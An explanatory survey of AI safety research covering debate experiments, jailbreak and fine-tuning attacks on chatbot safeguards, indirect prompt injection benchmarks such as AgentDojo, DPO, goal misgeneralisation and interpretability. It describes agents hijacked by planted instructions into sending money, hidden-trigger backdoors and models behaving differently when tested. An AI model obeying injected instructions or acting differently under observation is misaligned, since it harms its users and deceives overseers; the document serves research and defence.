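Michael and colleagues think debate worked better than in 2022 partly because it could always continue for another round, so a debater who lied had to expect a challenge. Judges could also ask questions and couldn't skim the story. But the evidence that human debate worked better than consultancy is modest. The difference had a p-value of 0.04, from a test that treats the sessions as independent even though the same few people took part repeatedly. The researchers also added consultancy four months into data collection, so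 the mix of participants differed between conditions, and they could only partly control for this.

### More persuasive debaters

A 2024 study led by Akbir Khan at University College London found an advantage for debate when the debaters were language models. The judges again couldn't see the story. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from the same year, NYU's Julian Michael credits Khan and his colleagues with getting leading models to argue well through careful prompting. The NYU researchers had acknowledged that they might not have prompted GPT-4 well enough.

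Khan's team also varied the debaters' skill. Judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Part of this contrast arose because Khan's AI judge was too easily persuaded. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) note in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that it agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time, and that the trend for debate was unclear among the most capable debaters.

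Arnesen and colleagues, also at NYU, used a model as the judge too, but first trained it on human judgements to make it less easily misled. They then trained a small open-weight model, Llama 3 8B, to debate against itself, rewarding speeches that raised the judge's confidence in the side they argued for, whether or not that side was right. Training the debaters this way still made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate on 433 test questions. Training consultants to be persuasive did not produce a similar gain. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants tended to quote less and repeat themselves.

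This improved on an earlier attempt at Anthropic. According to slides by Bowman, judge accuracy rose from 73% to 78% in that work, but Arnesen and colleagues say the work showed no significant increase.

The researchers also tested why debate helps. The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 72% when they averaged its verdicts on two consultants, one for each answer, and 75% when it read both consultants' speeches together. In debate, where each side could also reply to the other, it was right 77% of the time. Seven of the nine points gained over a single consultant therefore came from having both sides' arguments. Debates without replies did just as well as debates with them, which casts some doubt on a theory that relies on debaters refuting each other's lies.

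### GPQA and its later history

Stories are limited as a test of debate because the debaters quote more of the story in each round, so a long enough debate would show the judge all of it. Bowman wanted questions that a careful judge could not answer even with hours to spare and internet access. In 2023 David Rein and others at NYU produced GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A).

People with doctoral-level training in biology, physics or chemistry wrote the questions. Other specialists in the same subfield then tried them, to check that an expert could find the answer. Experts in other fields also tried them. They could search the web and often spent half an hour or more on a question. The best questions needed both difficult concepts and practical know-how, such as the colour of a compound that appears halfway through a reaction.

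Experts scored 65% and skilled non-experts 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Guessing among four options would give 25%. In December 2023, Bowman reported that GPT-4 with web search scored 39%.

Models have since mastered the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond for that model and puts the highest-scoring rivals from Google and Anthropic less than three points behind. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that experts answered correctly but at most one in three non-experts did. Because the questions were chosen this way, the experts' 65% isn't a fair comparison. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its main index in September, both because scores had reached the ceiling.

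GPQA is still useful for studying oversight because its questions remain hard for most people. Bowman said in 2023 that AI debates on GPQA would have to wait for better models, and those models now exist.

### Harder problems and newer results

Debate has a weaker record outside reading comprehension. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind had weaker models judge stronger ones on several kinds of task, including GPQA. They found no benefit on the exam-style questions, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, although a small study by Charlie George at the company Elicit had more encouraging results.

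In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and visual puzzles. The judge was a weaker model that could see the whole problem. One model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer. This avoids a weakness of the NYU comparison, where requiring a consultant to defend a wrong answer may make consultancy look worse than it is.

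Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, reducing how often judges endorsed wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at spotting wrong answers, so it had little to add, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable, much as Arnesen and colleagues had found. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

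A more basic problem appeared in debates about physics that Beth Barnes and Christiano ran at OpenAI. A dishonest debater could make an argument with so many steps that neither side could locate the mistake, even though both knew there was one. Michael and colleagues saw little of this, but their debaters could settle many disputes by quoting the story. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a new form of debate to reduce the danger. Another theoretical concern is the size of the gap in ability between judge and debater. According to Elasky and colleagues, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared debate with three other oversight games and found that debate worked best for a given gap, but that every method became less reliable as the supervised system grew stronger.

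Reading comprehension avoids several difficulties that real problems raise. The NYU debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't, but they weren't necessarily better at reasoning. A doctor's judgement, by contrast, may come from thousands of cases and have no single passage to support it. The judges also had no prior opinion about the stories, whereas many people have strong views about politics or ethics.

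The NYU researchers accept these limits. Their responses included GPQA and letting judges remain undecided. Bowman wants judges to give a confident verdict only when they have a fully satisfactory argument, so that debate produces no answer when the truth is too complicated to explain. In the 2023 experiment, judges with months of practice still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions.

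### Why use people as judges

Experiments with model judges are much quicker than those with human judges. The 2023 study took nearly a year from its first pilots to its final results. But researchers need human judges to find out how people go wrong, for example by stopping too early or trusting a false intuition. Bowman wonders whether people have blind spots that training cannot remove, and says this question falls between established scientific fields.

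The 84% accuracy may be too optimistic for very capable AI debaters. A system much better at deception than people might find ways to win that no student debater would think of.

A university is a convenient place for these experiments. NYU hired about half of its debate team, who came in for several hours a week over several months, and Bowman thinks law students would have worked just as well. The NYU Alignment Research Group also works closely with the linguistics department. Academics can also publish a failure without hurting a product, and both of the 2022 papers have titles that state the negative result.

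Training a competitive model with debate would be harder for a university. Michael expects it to need as much investment as companies already put into training on human ratings, including a lot of human feedback and computing.

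## Experiments on the strength of safeguards in American and European security labs

The debaters at New York University tried to mislead a human judge. Other university labs study people who try to mislead the AI system itself, for instance by wording a request so that a chatbot answers a question it would normally refuse. Robustness is how well a model's safeguards and performance hold up under unusual or hostile inputs.

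Much of this research comes from computer security, where people assume an adversary from the start. Machine learning researchers usually report a model's average accuracy on ordinary cases, but a filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests gives poor protection against someone who can find a request in the other 1% and reuse it. Security researchers therefore assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The first assumption goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers.

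These researchers came to AI through work on image classifiers. By changing a photograph in ways no person would notice, an attacker could make a classifier name the wrong object. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Nicholas Carlini and others, notes that an adversary can often reduce a system's accuracy from superhuman to that of random guessing. At Carnegie Mellon, Matt Fredrikson found weaknesses in image classifiers in 2020. His colleague Zico Kolter, who has since joined OpenAI's board, joked in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that he thought he had finished with such attacks until language models brought him back to them.

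### One weakness in several companies' models

The New York Times (2023) reported that people had been getting round OpenAI's safeguards by hand for months when the Carnegie Mellon team showed how to automate the process. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether hostile inputs developed on small open-weight models would also work against the closed models that companies sell. The team used 388 harmful requests and counted a model as failing if it made a reasonable attempt to comply.

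| Model | Developer | Failures without an attack | Failures under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | Anthropic | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The last column counts a model's safeguards as having failed if any of several hostile inputs worked. The best single input got past GPT-4's safeguards 34.5% of the time. PaLM 2 also looks worse than it should compared with the other models, because the researchers checked eight of its answers to each request.

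These models are now obsolete, but the finding that a weakness can carry over from one company's models to another's still matters. One of the open-weight models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain why OpenAI's models were so vulnerable. That explanation fits Google's models less well. Zou and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses.

The team warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. According to Fast Company, the warning gave the companies time to block the exact inputs in the paper, but not such attacks in general, and Kolter said his team had thousands more of these inputs. Fredrikson said nobody had a convincing way to stop the attacks, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*. American defence research agencies and the National Science Foundation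 paid for the work, and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, provided computing power.

### Safeguards that weaken with further training

Businesses often make their own chatbots by fine-tuning a general model on their own examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues, a team led from Princeton, tested whether a model's safeguards survive this fine-tuning. They collected 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the failure rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

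Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions, raised the failure rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and that of Meta's Llama 2 from 0.3% to 16.1%. Deliberate attacks did more damage. Training on 100 harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure rate from 1.8% to 91.8%. But the result with ordinary data is more troubling for honest customers, who would have no reason to suspect a problem. Qi and colleagues think the model may partly forget its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful may conflict with learning to refuse.

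Adding 500 examples of safe behaviour to the Alpaca data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure rate to 19.7%, still more than three times the original rate. Adding 1,000 did not reduce failures further. Testing the model afterwards can also miss unsafe behaviour. The researchers made a model that failed on only 4.2% of the test requests, but on 63.3% when the requests included a hidden trigger.

OpenAI's checks on customers' training data caught none of the attacks. The team reported them to the company before publishing and said new safeguards might follow, but did not name any.

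The problem remains unsolved. *GradShield* (2026) cites a large body of evidence that even harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals, and warns that small choices in testing can considerably change the measured result. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (2026) proposes strengthening a model during the developer's safety training, before customers can alter it. According to Arb Research, some researchers remove dangerous material from the original training data of open-weight models, hoping that a model that never learned it will be hard to corrupt.

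### AgentDojo at ETH Zurich

In 2023 Fredrikson thought a chatbot's bad answers did little direct harm, and worried more about future systems that would act without supervision. AI agents now read email, browse the web and make payments. They take in text from strangers while using their owners' accounts, and language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. Someone who controls a web page can plant instructions there that an agent may obey. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

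Florian Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich worked with the company Invariant Labs to build *AgentDojo*, a shared test of the problem (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four settings: office work, workplace messaging on Slack, travel booking and banking. Each setting pairs every user task with every attacker goal, so the office's 40 tasks and 6 goals make 240 cases. Slack adds 105, travel 140 and banking 144, for a total of 629.

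In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. A program then checks what happened to the accounts. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge, because the planted text might fool the judge as well. They report three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
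- Utility under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of the 629 cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

All three are necessary, since an agent that did nothing would be perfectly secure and completely useless.

The strongest single attack hijacked an agent running on GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. More capable models were often easier to hijack, partly because weaker ones failed to carry out the attacker's task. The best defence made the agent choose its tools before it read any untrusted text, which cut the rate to 7.5%. An agent asked to summarise email, for example, would then have no tool for sending it. But in 17% of cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack.

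Debenedetti and colleagues released the software, and many designers of defences adopted it. Armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, supported one of the researchers, and the Swiss National Science Foundation supported another.

### Why a fixed test can mislead

A fixed list of attacks is convenient because every defence faces the same test, but a defence can easily pass for the wrong reason. A filter might learn to spot phrases from the list, while a real attacker whose first attempt failed would try different words.

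Tramèr and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had failure rates near zero. Against the adapted attacks, most failed over 90% of the time. Two defences designed to keep the model focused on the user's instructions stopped about 99% of the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, but more than 95% of the adapted attacks succeeded against them. Participants in an online competition of over 500 people also broke both defences.

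Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power, so these rates are close to the worst case. But *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with a much weaker attacker, who sees only whether an attempt succeeds and doesn't know which defence is running. One filter, PIGuard, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but its failure rate rose to 28.0% when the attacker adapted. Of five defences that did well on the fixed test with that agent, only Progent, which restricts what the agent may do, still did well when the attacker adapted.

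Attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the text the agent was reading determine its actions, for example by asking it to do whatever an email required. Ma and colleagues point out that people commonly delegate this loosely.

Restrictions on an agent's actions look more promising than filters because they don't depend on recognising hostile text. Multi-CaMeL, a defence of this type for teams of agents, allowed no successful attacks on one benchmark, according to EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026). On another benchmark, the task completion rate with Multi-CaMeL was 3.2 percentage points lower than with separate safeguards on each agent. That would be a small loss if the protection also works against attackers who adapt to it.

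A more fundamental reason to doubt reported progress is that people disagree about what counts as a harmful answer, whereas a misclassified photograph is plainly a mistake. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at ETH Zurich and Anthropic argue that this makes robustness harder to define, achieve and measure than it was for image classifiers. They recommend studying narrower problems with precise definitions, but accept that demonstrations on real products are useful when the danger is clear.

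### Saarbrücken, Lausanne, Tübingen, Bonn and Prague

The vulnerability to indirect prompt injection that AgentDojo measures came to light largely through work at CISPA, Germany's national centre for information security in Saarbrücken. Ma and colleagues credit Kai Greshake and his co-authors with introducing this attack in 2023. Three of the co-authors, Sahar Abdelnabi, Thorsten Holz and Mario Fritz, were at CISPA, where Fritz leads a machine learning group. The team demonstrated the attack on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, but didn't estimate how often it would work. The German federal government pays 90% of CISPA's core budget and the state of Saarland pays the rest.

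At EPFL in Lausanne, Nicolas Flammarion's group tested chatbots against attackers who adapt. In 2024 Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Flammarion reported that such attacks had a 100% success rate against leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This result calls for some caution because GPT-4 judged the answers, and Rando and colleagues warn that automated judges often count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. EPFL, like ETH Zurich, is a federal institute that gets most of its money from the Swiss government. Researchers from both institutes worked with American colleagues on JailbreakBench, a shared test of chatbots' safeguards.

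Andriushchenko now runs a safety group at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, which works closely with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Germany's federal and state governments jointly fund the Max Planck institutes, while the ELLIS Institute started with money from the Hector Foundation, a private charity. Jonas Geiping leads another group in Tübingen. In 2024 he and his colleagues showed that hostile inputs can make a model reveal private data or waste its owner's computing power, as well as give forbidden answers.

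Florian Mai's mAI alignment lab at Bonn works on defences. In a 2025 paper on emergent misalignment, the lab explored safeguards that operate during fine-tuning, when the Princeton team had seen models lose theirs. In another paper that year, it used survey questions to align models with human values. Bonn is a state university, so North Rhine-Westphalia pays its basic costs.

Jan Kulveit leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University, a public university in Prague. In 2025 Walter Laurito, Kulveit and others found that language models choosing between products tended to favour descriptions written by language models over ones written by people. A business that relied on such a model could treat human sellers unfairly without knowing it, even with no attacker involved.

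### The debate over publishing weaknesses

Zou and colleagues accepted that their paper could help people get harmful material from public chatbots. They published it in full because the method was simple, similar methods were already in print, and any determined team would have found it. They thought the added harm was small for the time being because handmade attacks were already circulating. They expected the risks to grow once AI systems began to act on their own, as many now do.

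When researchers report a flaw in ordinary software, the company can usually fix it before they publish. In this case, companies could block particular inputs but couldn't fix the underlying weakness, so publishing the paper may have revealed it to attackers. Open-weight models are even harder to fix because developers can't update copies that people have already downloaded. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* blamed Meta's open release for letting attackers find flaws that closed models share. But open models also let university researchers find those flaws and warn the companies.

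Secrecy also has drawbacks. Rando and colleagues agree that hidden, complicated defences protect users, but argue that they prevent rigorous testing and that keeping researchers out has led to serious security breaches in the past. Without the work of Nasr and colleagues, people choosing a defence might still be relying on reported failure rates near zero.

This is a good case for publishing failure rates and their general causes. The case for publishing working attacks is weaker, since readers don't need them to learn that a safeguard fails. But other researchers need some examples to check the work.

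*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) reports on a public competition run by Gray Swan, a security company that Kolter co-founded. The organisers published only 95 of the attacks, all of which worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but on none of the closed models. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to British and American government institutes. Academics who want to check the results for closed models would have to attack the products themselves, with uncertain legal protection.

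### Results for recent models

In that competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times (about 3%), and every model failed at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are per attempt, so they can't show how much models have improved since the Carnegie Mellon study, which gave attackers several tries at each request.

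Even 0.5% is a high rate for an agent with access to a bank account. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, someone who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Some strategies also worked on about half of the 41 scenarios and on models from several families, so models from different families still share weaknesses.

Such testing is now routine. Gray Swan held its competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026, with government institutes and major developers as partners, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Research teams still find new weaknesses between rounds. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, and that Anthropic's Claude for Chrome was among the targets. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little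 improvement in the worst case.

These experiments can prove that a safeguard fails but not that it is secure, because a better attacker may still break it. They also don't measure how often criminals attack real users or how much damage results. Companies sometimes update closed models without announcing it, so a published failure rate may no longer describe the product on sale.

Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), for which Andriushchenko was a chapter lead. A model could therefore behave well in a test and badly afterwards. Even an agent that resisted every hostile email might pursue goals its developer never intended. Looking for such goals requires experiments on how models learn and what happens inside them.

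## Experiments on training and on the inner workings of models

Chatbots learn to give useful answers and refuse dangerous requests largely from people's judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. In early 2023 many groups were struggling to build open versions of this process, according to *Lecture 6* of Nathan Lambert's course on the subject. A team at Stanford then published a much simpler method.

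### Direct preference optimisation

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. They then ask people to choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred answer higher. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO, adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

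The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to ones that people have judged. The last stage therefore includes a penalty for moving too far from the model that developers started with, known as the reference model. The size of the penalty depends on a number, β (beta).

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the Stanford team used the fact that this problem has an exact solution. The best possible model would give an answer y to a prompt x the probability

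π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability for the answer, R is the reward, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write, so calculating it is impractical. But the formula can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

R(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

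In the usual mathematical model of people's choices, the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they have the same Z(x), and subtracting one reward from the other removes it. The team could therefore drop the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

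loss = −log σ(β[r_w − r_l])

The term r_w is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for the preferred answer to the reference model's. The term r_l is the same quantity for the rejected answer. The function σ converts any number into a probability.

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so r_w and r_l are both 0 and the loss is about 0.693. Suppose that after some training r_w is 2 and r_l is −1. The preferred answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely. If β is 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.554. If the model had instead moved the wrong way, with r_w at −1 and r_l at 2, the loss would be about 0.854, and training would adjust the model more strongly.

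Direct preference optimisation (DPO) did at least as well as PPO in the first tests. When judging summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's summary over one written by a person about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's best result. Human raters who compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's chose DPO's 58% of the time. When GPT-4 made the same comparison, it chose DPO's 54% of the time if its instructions mentioned conciseness and 47% if they didn't.

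Researchers took until about autumn 2023 to find the right data and settings for DPO. Each training adjustment had to be surprisingly small, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then adopted DPO, and many variants followed in 2024. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes several. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, so nobody has to compare pairs. Other variants drop the reference model or discourage needlessly long answers.

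Reinforcement learning has since returned for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so no reward model is needed. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed one popular algorithm, GRPO. It has the model write several answers to each question and compares their scores, which removes the need for a resource-intensive extra model that PPO uses, according to *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026). With DPO, the model learns from a fixed set of answers, so it can't try new ones and learn from the results. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as DPO's main drawback.

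DPO has therefore become one of several training stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, used it between ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and found that it improved reasoning and prepared the models for the last stage. Alignment researchers also use DPO routinely. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI affects the behaviour of models trained on it, fine-tuned its models on 2.1 million examples and then applied DPO with 150,000 pairs of answers.

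DPO reduced the compute needed to train models on preferences, but it doesn't improve the preference data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model trained this way may pick up biases in the data.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. A team led from Cambridge was the first to demonstrate this experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which appeared at a major conference in 2022.

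The best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the levels varied but the coin was always at the right end. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end.

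Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Such an agent can do much more damage than one that gets stuck. Earlier work by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell suggests that pursuing an imperfect substitute for the real goal can be catastrophic.

The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. To test this, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, rated positions just before the wall highest, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

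In another test, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Although the reward was correct, nothing in the agent's training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

In CoinRun, varying the training by putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. This remedy is easy when designers know which feature is misleading, but in a complicated task they may not know.

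*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a more general remedy, which is to train agents to minimise their largest regret. Regret is the gap between the best achievable reward in a level and what the agent earns there. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, so rare situations count for little. If the coin moved in only one level in 1,000, an agent that ignored it would lose at most 0.01 points per level on average, out of a possible 10. Its regret in that one level could be the full 10 points, so minimising the largest regret would penalise the mistake heavily. The researchers proved that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training comes close to the best average reward, but not when it comes close to the smallest possible maximum regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods did better than ordinary training, although they didn't always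 find the ideal policy.

Evidence from video games may not apply to chatbots. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a possible case in which OpenAI's InstructGPT competently answered questions about how to commit crimes. It may have learned to be helpful in general, although its developers wanted it to help only with acceptable requests. This explanation was a conjecture, and a badly specified reward could have produced the same behaviour.

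The CoinRun researchers met through AI Safety Camp, a programme outside the universities. One of them, Jacob Pfau, was then at Edinburgh and later joined the alignment group at New York University. David Krueger, who was at Cambridge and has since moved to Montreal, joined the project after the first version was public and helped define the problem.

### Tracing a fact through a model

An agent that pursued the coin and one that just ran right would have behaved the same during training. Interpretability researchers hope to tell such systems apart by looking inside them. Researchers at MIT, Northeastern University in Boston and the Technion in Israel developed one influential method, called causal tracing. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), they used it to find where a language model recalls a fact.

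A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the layer updates in two ways. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward module then processes each token separately. Causal tracing runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record every hidden state. The model should predict "Seattle".
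2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", so the model no longer has clear information about the subject and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one hidden state from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes much more likely again, that state probably carries information the model needs.

Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where the information travels. Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, feed-forward modules contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

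The team concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers store facts about a subject, and tested this by changing one module to insert a false fact. After they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as a physician even when the prompt was reworded, but it didn't describe the physicist Robert Millikan as one. Across a large set of such edits, the new fact carried over to reworded prompts 96.4% of the time. The model still favoured the right answer for similar subjects 75.4% of the time, close to the 78.1% before editing. With ordinary fine-tuning, that figure was only 40.4%.

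The edits worked, but that didn't prove that tracing had found the right place to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), researchers at the University of North Carolina and Google compared tracing results with edit success for 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Edits generally worked no better in the layers where tracing had found the fact. At the layer the MIT and Northeastern team had recommended, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero.

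The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing was also little help when Hase and colleagues tried erasing or strengthening facts. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit in one layer can override information from another.

Causal tracing shows where information about a fact passes through a model, and it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name. The result matters for safety because researchers might hope to remove dangerous knowledge by finding where it is in a model and editing that spot. They would need to test the edit separately, since finding the knowledge doesn't guarantee that editing there will remove it.

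### Finding what a model knows at Berkeley

Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley has studied another use of a model's internal activity, which is to check whether the model internally represents its answer as false. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and one trained on people's ratings may learn to make errors that the raters can't detect. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to find a signal of truth inside a model without using answers labelled as right or wrong.

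They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and recorded the model's internal activity for each. They then searched for a pattern in the activity that would assign each statement a probability of being true. Since exactly one statement in each pair is true, the two probabilities, p₁ and p₂, should add up to 1 and shouldn't both be near a half. The method looks for the pattern that minimises

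(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The method favours consistent and confident answers, since probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, it was 4% more accurate on average than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt led the model to give wrong answers.

The method's weakness is that the two statements differ in more than their truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the same conditions, and gave examples in which the method picked up a more prominent feature, such as the opinion of a character in the prompt. Burns and colleagues had shown that the model contains useful information, but a pattern that fits the rules of logic might still track what somebody believes rather than what is true.

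Steinhardt has continued this work with Alexander Pan and Lijie Chen. In 2024 the three trained a language model to answer questions in ordinary English about a model's internal activity. This could let researchers ask about many subjects without designing a new test for each, but they would still need to check whether the answers were true.

### Changing internal activity at MIT

Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT has used models' internal activity to make training safer. Developers often search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. This gives little protection against kinds of attack that nobody has tried. In 2024 Hadfield-Menell, Stephen Casper (a doctoral student in the group) and others tested an alternative called latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity directly and trains the model to behave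 well anyway.

The researchers tested the method on image classification, text classification and text generation. It usually protected models better against unfamiliar attacks than the standard approach did, and the models also performed better on ordinary inputs. The test was less severe than the security labs' adaptive attacks.

### From small models to large ones

Many of these experiments used models that were small even at the time. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores about 25%. Much more capable open-weight models were available, but they were hard to run. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which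 is too much for even ten of the 80-gigabyte GPUs common in research.

DPO has also worked well on larger models. The Stanford team tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and the Olmo 3 family, whose training includes DPO, has a model with 32 billion. The evidence on causal tracing at larger scale is weaker. Hase and colleagues tested nothing larger than GPT-J and warned that their conclusions might not apply to bigger models, so both the original findings and the criticism of them may not apply to today's leading systems.

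David Bau, a co-author of the tracing study, leads the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) at Northeastern, which makes such checks easier by letting researchers run experiments inside large open models without owning the computers. The US National Science Foundation says it awarded the project $9 million. A centre at the University of Illinois provides the computing.

A researcher uses an ordinary computer to write an experiment, such as one that changes a few numbers in a model's middle layer. Software called NNsight turns the instructions into a small file and sends it to NDIF, where the model is already running. NDIF carries out the experiment and returns only the results the researcher asked for. In one demonstration, changing three internal values made a model complete a sentence with "lie" instead of "truth". Several people can share one copy of a model, which spreads the cost.

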